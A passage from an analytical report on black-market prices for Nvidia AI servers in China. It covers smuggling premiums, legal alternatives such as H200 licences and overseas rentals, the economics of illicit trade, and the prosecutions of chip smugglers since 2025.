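Better chips may still affect the premium. Testing this would require comparing premiums on different generations under similar conditions. The closest available comparison is between the B200 in July 2025, when its premium was about 1.5, and the B300 a few months later. The B300's premium was about 1.2 using Reuters' American price of $500,000, or just under 1.5 using the *Financial Times*' price of $400,000. The newer chip cost more in yuan, but its premium was no higher. Two observations are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the model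 in which buyers' legal alternatives, rather than the chip's speed, limit the premium.

Buyers do not seem to have been competing mainly for the most advanced hardware, because prices rose faster for an older chip than for the newest. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the price of the B300 roughly doubled, while servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with start-ups, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. Chinese companies were also modifying gaming chips to run AI models.

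The broad rise in prices suggests that all kinds of computing power had become scarce. Firms that could no longer afford a B300 probably bid up the price of whatever other Nvidia hardware they could find. The increases for the A100 and the workstation card may be somewhat exaggerated, because their later prices are the highest that traders mentioned rather than typical ones.

### The price of a unit of computing

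The table converts the same figures into a price per H100-equivalent (H100e). Nvidia rates the B300 at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or 2.3 H100e, so an eight-chip server provides about 18.2 H100e. The A100 performs 624 trillion, or 0.32 H100e. Tom's Hardware does not specify how many chips the A100 servers contained, and manufacturers have sold models with four and with eight, so the table shows both.

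| Server | Computing power | Price per H100e, late 2025 | Price per H100e, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B300s | 18.2 H100e | 220,000 yuan | 440,000 yuan |
| Eight A100s | 2.5 H100e | 79,000 yuan | 238,000 yuan |
| Four A100s | 1.3 H100e | 159,000 yuan | 476,000 yuan |

In mid-2026, a unit of computing on a B300 cost nearly twice as much as on an A100 if the A100 servers had eight chips, and slightly less if they had four. The number of chips remains uncertain, and it matters a good deal for estimating how much buyers value new hardware. If the servers had eight, buyers were paying extra for what the B300 offers besides raw speed, such as far more memory and lower electricity use for the same work. They may also have been paying for its 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100e does not count. By TPP, which does, the B300's price per unit was only about a quarter higher.

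The change over those months does not depend on the number of chips. The price of A100 computing tripled while that of B300 computing doubled, so the A100 became 50% more expensive relative to the B300. Buyers were paying proportionally less extra for the newer chip than before, while prices rose for smuggled servers of all kinds.

The yuan figures are safer to use than the dollar figures, because Tom's Hardware converts the same 600,000 yuan to both $82,000 and $67,000. That sum would be about $88,000 at the exchange rate Reuters used.

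By late November, the price of a B300 server in China had reached about 1.2 million yuan per H100-equivalent (H100e), or $165,000 to $177,000 depending on the exchange rate. An American buyer who paid $550,000 for the same server paid about $30,000 per H100e.

### Buying in China against renting in America

The November price was also extreme compared with rents. Liquid Compute, a company that tracks rental prices, put the American rate for a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. Eight chips cost about $57.50 an hour at that rate, so $3 million would rent them continuously for nearly six years. The $550,000 price of a server bought in the United States would rent them for about 13 months.

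The six-year figure depends on the rental rate. SpaceX, which also rents out chips, had reportedly cut its short-term rates for small clusters of B200s and B300s to between $10 and $12 an hour. At those rates, $3 million would pay for only about three and a half to four and a half years of rental. The purchase price also excludes electricity, space and repairs, which rental rates normally include. A Chinese owner would therefore need longer than the simple division implies before buying became cheaper than renting.

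A firm could have reasons to buy at such a price even if it could get computing another way, so Freedom Bunker's commentary goes too far in concluding that nobody would. An owner can resell the server, and a firm that bought a B300 server for 4 million yuan in late 2025 had made a large paper profit a year later. Some firms may be unwilling to send their data to a foreign company's machines. Others may expect rents to keep rising, or have customers who need capacity at once.

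For most Chinese buyers, the relevant rent is the one charged in China. In April, according to Pan and colleagues, a B300 server rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. The purchase price was then 7 million yuan, or about three years' rent. At the same ratio, a 22-million-yuan server would rent for about 600,000 yuan a month, which is roughly $15 per chip per hour and twice Liquid Compute's American rate. Rents may not have risen that far, but an owner would have to charge that much to recover the purchase price as quickly as in April.

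By mid-2026, a *Financial Times* survey found that chip rents in China matched or exceeded those in the United States, whereas in 2024 they had been lower. Rental and purchase prices had risen together, so speculation by dealers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why the price rose in 2026

The first increase roughly doubled the B300's price between late 2025 and June 2026, as enforcement tightened. Reuters' sources linked the scarcity to the March prosecution of a Supermicro co-founder. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which disrupted the routes traders had used to re-export servers. Chinese customs also blocked the H200s that Washington had agreed to license, so firms could not buy those instead.

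The steepest rise came next, from about $1.1 million in June to $2.8 million in October. Over the summer, Nvidia told foreign cloud companies that future agreements would require at least 51% of their revenue to come from customers outside China, according to TechRadar. The company also cut the number of Asian firms approved to buy its AI chips by more than half during the year. Those measures would have made it harder to rent chips abroad and to find servers to divert. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) links the quota to the surge in black-market prices, though the timing does not prove that the quota caused it.

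Most of the price increase came before BIS announced its November rule on remote access. The price rose from 4 million yuan to about 19 million by October, and in late November it was only 7 to 15% higher, depending on the exchange rate. Dealers may have raised their prices in anticipation of the rule, and its full effect may take months to appear.

Demand for AI was growing throughout. Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by Reuters. Companies with so many new users need more chips, including older ones, which would help to explain why the A100's price recovered. When supply is nearly fixed, even moderate growth in demand can raise the price sharply.

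Worldwide shortages, particularly of memory, explain a smaller part. They raise prices both inside and outside China, so dividing the Chinese price by the American one removes much of their effect. Reuters put the American price of a B300 server at about $500,000 in late 2025, and most later figures lie between $550,000 and $600,000. On those numbers, the premium rose from 1.2 to at least 5. Even if the American price had reached $1.2 million, the highest listing, the premium would still have doubled to 2.5. That leaves a large increase specific to China, most likely from tighter supply and rising demand together. The published prices are not enough to separate the two.

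### A surplus on the other side of the border

While dealers in Shenzhen were running out of B300s, sellers elsewhere had too many. They began offering thousands of the chips after the November rule, according to CNBC interviews with three people, cited in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said that one seller had named the rule as its reason for selling. The other two interviewees said that the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

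Data centres in Asia also tried to "broker" their spare capacity into the United States, according to Liquid Compute's chief executive (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). His company's index for the B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 in late November, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. Some of that fall may have come before BIS announced the rule on 16 November.

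It is unclear how large the surplus was. A Goldman Sachs specialist quoted by Freedom Bunker relayed a report that multi-year rental rates for some advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks, but said the rental indices on Bloomberg's terminals had not fallen. He thought the weakness was concentrated in Southeast Asia and in the resale and rental markets. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, had said the day after the announcement that demand for the company's chips far exceeded supply. The largest cloud companies could also probably absorb thousands of chips without much trouble, because they buy far more than that.

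One reseller said that B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, while American rents slipped. A worldwide AI boom or a memory shortage would have pushed both up. A rule that kept Chinese customers from renting chips in third countries would fit these price movements, because it would leave those chips without customers and send the customers back to a Chinese market with few chips to offer.

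## How legal alternatives change illicit demand

In principle, a buyer will pay a smuggler no more than the best legal alternative would cost. A Chinese firm therefore has more reason to call a black-market dealer in Shenzhen if it can no longer rent chips in Malaysia, and less reason if it can order H200s from Nvidia. Washington and Beijing have abruptly changed these alternatives several times since 2025, which gives some chance to see how buyers respond. The effect of each change is hard to isolate, however, because supply, enforcement or Chinese policy moved at the same time.

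### The H20 ban of April to July 2025

In April 2025 the US began requiring a licence for the H20, which had been Nvidia's main legal product in China. The *Financial Times* counted more than $1 billion in sales of B200s and other restricted Nvidia chips over the next three months. About two-fifths of that total came from one distributor, Gate of the Era. The newspaper relied on evidence of particular deals, so it probably missed some sales.

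From May, the sellers openly promoted the B200 on social media and offered testing and after-sales support, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, a summary of the press coverage.

At dealers' prices at the time, $1 billion would have bought 2,000 to 2,400 eight-chip B200 servers, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips. One B200 equals about 15 H20s in TPP, so $1 billion spent entirely on B200s would have matched about 250,000 to 290,000 H20s. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, an average of 250,000 a quarter, so smugglers may have replaced about as much raw arithmetic as the ban blocked. They replaced much less of the H20's usefulness for running trained models, because the H20 had fast memory despite being weak in arithmetic.

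Those sales cannot all be attributed to the H20 ban. The *Financial Times* had no matching count for the three months before April, so the size of the increase is unknown. The B200 was also a new product, and its sales would probably have grown that spring under any rules. Washington also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May. Most of the smuggled servers passed through Southeast Asia, especially Malaysia and Thailand, so the decision left the main route open just as the H20 ban gave buyers a reason to use it.

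The end of the episode is more suggestive. In July the US said it would license the H20 again, and the *Financial Times* reported that black-market sales of the B200 then fell. The announcement and the report came in the same month, so the report could cover only a few weeks of weaker sales, and few newly licensed H20s could have arrived by then. Buyers were probably reacting to the prospect of legal supply. A firm that expects to be able to order chips legally soon has a reason to postpone an expensive purchase from a smuggler, even if it would eventually have made one.

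How far illicit demand fell is unclear. DIGITIMES described Chinese demand for the B200, H100 and H200 as still robust after Washington allowed H20 sales again. Some buyers would have had little use for the H20. A company running a model to answer users' questions could switch back to it, but one training a large model would have needed about 15 times as many chips. China then restricted H20 imports itself before the legal supply could recover, so the full effect on illicit demand was never seen.

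### 879,868 approvals and almost no deliveries

The H200 should have provided a better test, because it is about 6.7 times as powerful as the H20 by TPP. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 (879,868, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

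That article and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) name some of the buyers. Each company's total in the table includes approvals for its subsidiaries.

| Buyer | H200s and similar chips approved, December 2025 to May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
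| BYD | 4,000 |
| All others | 283,088 |

BIS appears to have capped what one supplier could sell to one buyer at 75,000 chips, a number that recurs often. Tencent and ByteDance each got approval for 75,000 chips from Nvidia and, through subsidiaries, another 75,000 from AMD, for a total of 150,000 each.

The 3.4 million requested chips are a poor measure of what Chinese firms would have bought. At Nvidia's list price for China, which works out at about $27,500 per H200, they would have cost around $93 billion. Tencent, one of the largest customers, planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, a little over $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. Applicants probably asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to approve only part of what they requested. The requests still suggest that demand for legal chips was far larger than the trade in smuggled ones.

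Hardly any of the approved chips reached China. BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved orders as "Approved, not shipped". Reuters reported the same month that about ten companies had clearance but none had received a delivery, according to Outlook India. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. By November, Nvidia said that "despite receiving some licences, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. AMD told reporters only that it follows US export law, so less is known about its deliveries.

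China caused much of the blockage. Beijing held an emergency meeting soon after President Trump's announcement in December 2025, and early in 2026 it told technology companies to pause H200 purchases. Some sources thought it would make an exception for university laboratories. Customs officers then held H200s at the border, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*. Firms with urgent needs began asking resellers for H200s. An eight-chip H200 server cost about $330,000 on the black market, 50% more than Nvidia's list price for China.

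These buyers turned to smugglers for a chip that Washington was willing to license, so the 50% markup partly reflects Beijing's restrictions. It may also compensate sellers for extra risk. Reselling banned American chips had been safe inside China, but the customs crackdown made H200s harder to bring in and riskier to handle.

### What an unused approval can test

A firm compares the smuggler's price with that of computing power it can actually get. An approved but undelivered H200 is of no use to a firm with work to do this month, so its best legal alternative costs as much as it did before BIS approved the sale. The approval matters only to firms that can wait and believe that delivery will follow. The July 2025 fall in B200 sales may have depended on such a belief. By the spring of 2026, Chinese buyers had seen two legal openings yield little.

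For this reason, the surge in B300 prices during 2026 is poor evidence against legal sales. BIS approved almost 880,000 chips, but they never arrived, so the black market boom shows almost nothing about what would have happened if they had. The claim that the H200 policy would have shrunk the black market if Beijing had cooperated is also untested.

A real test of whether legal chips displace smuggled ones would need several months of large deliveries. If they do, the H200's resale price should fall first, towards the list price. The B300's premium should fall later and by less, because an H200 is only a partial substitute for it. Chinese-made chips might also become cheaper or easier to find.

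Some customers would have no legal supply even if every approved H200 were delivered. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records described in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. It could not expect a licence, however many H200s BIS approved for Tencent. A large legal supply might still make it easier for the university to find chips, because some licensed buyers or their suppliers could resell theirs.

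### Renting abroad before and after November 2026

While H200s sat at the border, Chinese firms were renting better chips in other countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented overseas capacity makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of this rental demand goes to Southeast Asia. These figures imply that data centres there provide about 15% of the computing power available to Chinese firms.

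Garcia Herrero, an economist, also estimated how far the region's data centres depend on Chinese business. She links 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to China through known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. The estimate appears to cover all data-centre capacity, not just AI chips, and she notes that there are no public data on how much of it serves Chinese firms. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45%.

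Renting mattered most to the firms with the largest needs. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Even if he is right, his post alone doesn't establish whether those companies rented the chips legally or used smuggled ones.

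Demand began to shift before BIS changed the rules. Early in November, allegations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed led Chinese firms to expect tighter controls. On 12 November, Reuters' sources said that one major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure capacity abroad, other firms had contacted data-centre operators to reserve it, and smaller AI developers were considering doing the same. Two of the sources said traders had begun stockpiling banned chips inside China because buyers feared a wider crackdown on smuggling (Reuters, via The Business Times).

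Firms thus tried to secure chips from both legal and illegal sources when they thought they might lose those sources. The stockpiling also makes it harder to measure the rule's effect, because some of the extra illicit demand came before the rule.

When the rule took effect on 19 November, rents changed more visibly than purchase prices. Chinese B300 rents rose nearly 10%, which one reseller attributed to clients leasing servers instead of buying them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) ties the rise to the closing of overseas access. Dealers' asking price for a B300 server stayed at about 22 million yuan.

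Rents had been rising before the rule. B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November 2026, according to figures from the chip-price tracker Silicon Data reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. That is about 4% a month, so a rise of nearly 10% in two or three weeks was unusually fast. American rents for the B300 began to fall in October, after rising from $4.55 an hour a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The rule cannot have caused that fall, which began before it, but it may well explain why Chinese rents rose so quickly.

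Renters had reason to look for another provider before buying hardware, because they had been paying by the hour or month and a 22-million-yuan server would require far more cash at once. But many of the B300s for rent inside China must be smuggled, because the US has never licensed that chip for sale there. Higher rents therefore give Chinese data centres a reason to buy more smuggled servers, even when their tenants never deal with a smuggler.

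The purchase price might have held steady for several reasons. Existing overseas contracts can continue until at least February 2027, so many tenants have not yet lost access. Buyers had also expected legal access to tighten. A week before the rule, Downing described both overseas rentals and permitted Nvidia cards as increasingly scarce. And dealers had few servers to sell at the price they quoted.

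About ten days after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Any later jump in Chinese prices could therefore come from displaced renters, fewer servers to smuggle into China, or both.

### Where the displaced money went

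China's largest technology companies responded mainly by planning to buy Chinese chips. In early December, Reuters reported that Tencent might move as much as half of its 2027 budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and most of it if it lost all access to Nvidia. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar shifts. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, none had settled on an amount because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

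The black market would struggle to absorb such budgets. Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 8,000 eight-chip B300 servers at the American price of $550,000, but fewer than 1,400 at the black-market price of 22 million yuan. The *Financial Times* put sales by all dealers at $1 billion over three months of 2025, and even the smaller number of servers is well over half of what that sum would have bought then. A company trying to spend its whole budget in Shenzhen would probably drive the price up further, and it would also take the sanctions risk that large Chinese firms have long tried to avoid.

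Some of the demand went unmet. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China." Z.ai, a Chinese model developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas access could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Reuters' sources expected AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and Alibaba told investors that it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

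When tighter export controls cut off a legal source of computing, only part of the lost supply turned into illicit demand. Firms also reserved what capacity they could elsewhere, rented computing power in China, switched to Chinese chips, delayed their models or cut their plans. The share that became illicit demand is unknown, but it is probably smaller for companies like Tencent than for start-ups with less to lose from American sanctions.

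### What Chinese chips can replace

Chinese chips are the one alternative that Washington cannot withdraw, though it can make them harder to manufacture. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55 to 75% below Nvidia's H100, according to Garcia Herrero. It would therefore take 2.2 to 4 of them to match one H100, and 5 to 9 to match one B300 in 8-bit arithmetic. Real systems may need more, because splitting work across more chips requires more communication between them.

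The Chinese government claims that Chinese chips match the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two chips Nvidia designed for China. Tom's Hardware reports that China still had no equal to the H200 in January 2026. If both are right, domestic chips could replace the chips the US allowed in 2024 but not those it agreed to license in 2026.

Software also makes it harder to switch to Huawei chips. Most developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, so they would have to rewrite and test the code that controls how the chip does its calculations. Switching is easier for running a finished model than for training one. A company that serves a model can recover the cost of adapting its operations because it repeats them millions of times, while a training team keeps changing its methods and can lose weeks of work to a fault.

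DeepSeek has shown that it can serve users with Huawei chips. On 1 December 2026, it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, along with two hours of measurements from live use, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The system could reuse stored results for 97% of them, which left about 3,000 new tokens to process per request.

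Such work probably makes a chip whose main weakness is arithmetic look better than it is, because the system avoids most of the heavy calculation on the input and spends much of its time reading stored results from memory. DeepSeek's measurements are good evidence that Huawei chips can run a popular model in production, but they don't show much about whether those chips could train its successor.

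Buyers still strongly prefer Nvidia chips for training. A leading model may take thousands of B300s, and in a *Washington Post* story relayed by Tom's Hardware, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called Nvidia's hardware a "decisive factor." According to the same story, other chips could run finished models as well or better. Many known black-market customers order only a few hundred chips and may use them mostly to run models for users, so Chinese chips could in principle meet much of the demand that now goes to the black market.

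Reuters' sources said that China does not yet produce enough AI chips to meet demand. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding, and AI chip designers compete for its capacity with makers of phone and car chips. TSMC in Taiwan suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule and was generally steering them towards older 28 and 40 nanometre processes, which cannot produce competitive AI chips.

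Beijing's pressure on firms to buy domestic chips can increase demand for smuggled foreign ones. A ban on H200 imports guarantees customers for Huawei and Cambricon, which already have more than they can supply. Firms that cannot get enough Chinese chips must rent computing power, wait or buy smuggled foreign chips. In the longer run, guaranteed sales may help Chinese manufacturers invest and improve, which would lower the cost of legal chips and so reduce the premium on smuggled ones.

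Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that buyers' last resort is an older Nvidia chip or a repurposed gaming chip. Except for some of the gaming chips, these substitutes are also bought on the black market, so switching to them doesn't take demand out of it.

### Would legal sales shrink the trade?

There are two main arguments for selling more chips to China legally. One, which Grunewald and Aird made in 2023, is that few firms would pay a smuggler for chips they could order from Nvidia. The other, which Nvidia emphasizes more, is that restrictions help its Chinese competitors. Huang has said the restrictions speed up China's drive to develop its own chips, and Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the US, according to The Tech Portal.

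Critics reply that legal sales give China more computing power than they take away from smugglers. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its licensed sales. If so, legal sales could supply the black market as well as compete with it.

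Whether legal sales increase China's total depends on what they replace:

net gain = *L* − *S* − *D* − *R*

Here *L* is the computing power sold legally, *S* is the smuggled computing power that buyers no longer want, *D* is the output that Chinese chipmakers lose, and *R* is the overseas capacity that Chinese firms stop renting.

If suppliers had delivered everything BIS approved, legal sales (*L*) would have been at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is several hundred thousand. Even if legal sales had prevented that much smuggling, the reduction in smuggling (*S*) would have been smaller than *L*.

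Lost Chinese production would not have made up the difference in the short run. Chinese chipmakers sell everything they have the capacity to make, so *D* would have been close to zero. *R* is harder to judge, because a firm with H200s at home might rent less abroad. But Chinese companies were short of computing power throughout 2026 and would probably have used both. The critics have the better argument about total computing power over a year or two.

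Legal sales can reduce smuggling and still raise China's total computing power. The H800 period and the H20 episode both suggest that buyers turn to smugglers less when a legal chip is available or expected, although the evidence is thin. An official who cares mainly about the number of B300s in China might accept more H200s in exchange for fewer smuggled Blackwell chips, but one who cares about total computing power would not.

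Nvidia's argument about competitors concerns the longer term, and the budget changes after November partly support it. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance turned to Chinese suppliers when Washington restricted rented Nvidia chips. The extra money cannot quickly produce more chips while SMIC is short of capacity, but it could pay for new factories, better designs and better software. Beijing also pushed firms towards domestic chips when American policy was more relaxed, for example by blocking the H200, so it is unclear how much Nvidia sales would have slowed the shift.

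Some opponents of relying on chip controls do not propose legal sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) argues that demand for AI has made the controls hard to enforce and that the grey market is growing faster than regulators can respond. It recommends combining chip controls with limits on training and on who can use powerful models. The shortages that dealers reported by November fit the paper's claim about rising demand better than its claim that the grey market is outgrowing regulators' ability to respond. DeepSeek, its main example of a company overcoming the controls, is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the company trained its best-known early models on legally sold H800s.

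According to 方, President Trump has said that the US might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two to three years, once a newer generation was available. If the US kept doing this, legal chips would stay two to three years behind the best ones. At the historical rate of progress in 16-bit performance per dollar, a chip that old would offer between a half and about a third of a new chip's performance for the same money. In the simple model, the most that buyers would pay for a smuggled new chip would then stay at roughly 2 to 2.8 times its outside price, however fast hardware improved. Discounts on older chips would lower that range, and their higher electricity use would raise it. The limit would hold only if enough older chips reached buyers, which also depends on Chinese customs.

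## What smuggling costs, what it pays and how prosecutions change the sum

At the prices reported in late 2025, a smuggler could buy an eight-chip B300 server for about $500,000 and sell it in China for $590,000, a margin of $90,000 before expenses. By November 2026, dealers were asking roughly $3 million for a server that cost perhaps $550,000 abroad, a margin of $2.45 million, or 27 times the late-2025 figure.

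The second premise of the argument against chip controls is that profits like these draw more people and money into smuggling. Economists have studied this idea in drug markets for decades. Court cases since 2025 show what some chip smugglers paid, earned and lost.

### The economics of illegal goods

In *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh what they might gain against what they might suffer. In its simplest form, a crime pays if

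gain > probability of punishment × cost of punishment

Authorities can reduce crime by catching more offenders or punishing them more harshly. If offenders cared only about the average outcome, doubling their chance of being caught would deter them as much as doubling the sentence. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts usually thought the chance of being caught mattered more.

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to drug dealers in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Dealers charge customers more to make up for the risk of prison and the goods they lose, so enforcement works rather like a tax. Reuter and Kleiman also argued that seizing drugs near the start of the supply chain raises retail prices very little, because the drugs are still cheap to replace.

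Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman put the same idea into a formula in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006). If anyone can enter the trade, competition pushes the price down until sellers only just cover their costs:

*P* = (*c* + *qF*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *P* is the price, *c* is the cost of supplying one unit, *q* is the share of units the authorities catch, and *F* is the punishment for each unit caught, expressed in money.

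Their best-known result is that tougher enforcement sends more money to smugglers when buyers are reluctant to cut back, even though fewer goods get through. If enforcement doubles the price of a smuggled server and buyers take 30% fewer, they spend 40% more in total. If they take 65% fewer, they spend 30% less. How reluctant chip buyers are to cut back depends on how good their legal alternatives are.

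The drug models fit chips imperfectly because nobody can make B300s in secret, whereas farmers can plant more coca when the price of cocaine rises. Nearly every smuggled chip starts with an apparently legal sale, which manufacturers can refuse to make. If a higher price attracts twice as many smugglers but manufacturers don't let any more servers reach them, the newcomers will mostly bid against one another for the same machines.

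### How many servers a smuggler can afford to lose

Leaving out punishment and all expenses except hardware, a trader breaks even when the servers that arrive pay for those that don't:

(1 − *q*) × *P* = *c*, so *q* = 1 − *c*/*P*

Since *P*/*c* is the smuggling premium, the share a trader can lose and still break even depends only on the premium. The table uses an assumed cost of $550,000 per server.

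| Sale price in China | Premium | Share of servers a trader can lose and still break even | Deliveries needed to pay for one lost server |
|---|---|---|---|
| $660,000 | 1.2 | 17% | 5 |
| $825,000 | 1.5 | 33% | 2 |
| $1,045,000 | 1.9 | 47% | 1.1 |
| $1,540,000 | 2.8 | 64% | 0.6 |
| $3,000,000 | 5.5 | 82% | 0.2 |

At a premium of 1.5, hardware makes up two-thirds of the sale price, so a seizure hurts a chip smuggler far more than it hurts a cocaine dealer. When a server sells for $3 million, hardware makes up less than a fifth of the price. One successful delivery then pays for more than four lost servers, and Reuter and Kleiman's point about cheap replacement begins to apply to chips too. Seizures therefore deter less when the premium is high, which supports the second premise.

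A high premium also lets a smuggler make a fortune while taking fewer risks. At a premium of 1.5, a trader has to deliver 73 servers to clear $20 million before other costs, but at a price of $3 million a server, nine are enough.

### Who keeps the premium

The calculation assumes that the person who sells a server for $3 million bought it for $550,000, but several people may handle it, and each wants a share. A trader who pays a middleman $1.5 million per server can lose only half of his servers and still break even. If he pays $2.5 million, he can lose only 17%, about the same as a trader who bought directly from a manufacturer when the premium was 1.2.

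The people who can get hold of servers in the first place probably have the most bargaining power. In a Taiwanese case from August 2026, prosecutors allege that a sales manager at Super Micro, a large American server manufacturer, agreed to share the proceeds of an illegal sale with a colleague, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). They also allege that false invoices were used to take about NT$39 million, a little over $1 million, from one of Super Micro's distributors. As the premium rises, smugglers can offer more to someone who can approve a sale. At November 2026 prices, a 64-server order would yield a gross margin of about $157 million, enough to offer a salaried manager many years' pay.

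Smugglers sometimes risk their customers' money instead of their own. The Wire China describes a January 2025 order in which a company linked to a Chinese group wired $1.5 million to a Houston firm, Hao Global. Two days later, the firm's owner paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on 2,400 Nvidia chips priced at $55.6 million, less than 3% of the total. A smuggler who uses customers' money needs little capital and may lose little if customs officers seize the goods. In that case the Chinese buyer bears the risk and will probably pay less for the chips as a result.

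### Prison and the size of the business

The risk of prison adds more to the cost of each server for small smuggling operations than for large ones. Suppose five people run a smuggling ring, each has a 30% chance of going to prison for five years, and each would want $1 million for every year served. Together they would need $7.5 million to make the risk worthwhile. That adds $375,000 to the cost of each server if they deliver 20, but only $15,000 if they deliver 500. Even if the larger operation raised each person's chance of prison to 90%, the added cost would be $45,000 a server.

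These figures are invented, but the same will be true whenever punishment grows more slowly than the business. At the $90,000 margin of late 2025, the small ring would have lost money while the large one made a good profit. At a margin of $2.45 million, both would profit. Enforcement therefore favours large smugglers most when the premium is low, and a high premium makes small-scale smuggling profitable again. Grunewald and Aird estimated in 2023 that real cloud companies acting as fronts could break even on a much smaller markup than shell companies placing small orders, which also suggests that size helps.

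Conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiring to smuggle goods or to defraud the United States carries up to five years each, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Courts can also impose fines that grow with the profits. Hao Global could have to pay up to twice its gross gain, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*. If "gain" means profit, a fine of twice the gain deters on its own only when the chance of paying it is above 50%, because a smuggler who makes $10 million and is fined $20 million ends up losing $10 million, the same amount he would have gained by escaping. This threshold is the same whatever the premium on smuggled chips.

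Punishment also comes slowly. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker in the Super Micro case, will be sentenced in September 2027, almost four years after the alleged scheme began. Until then he is under home detention, and two bank accounts are frozen, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Arrest therefore brings hardship long before any sentence, but mostly to people who may already have been earning money for years.

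### The main prosecutions

The table lists what prosecutors allege, except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Case | Scale | Chips | Period | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, of which at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | B200, H100, H200 | October 2023 to late 2025 | Charges in March 2026; one guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
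| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million exported or nearly exported (admitted) | H100, H200; A100 in the wider investigation | November 2023 to November 2025 | One man and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025; charges against two more men followed |
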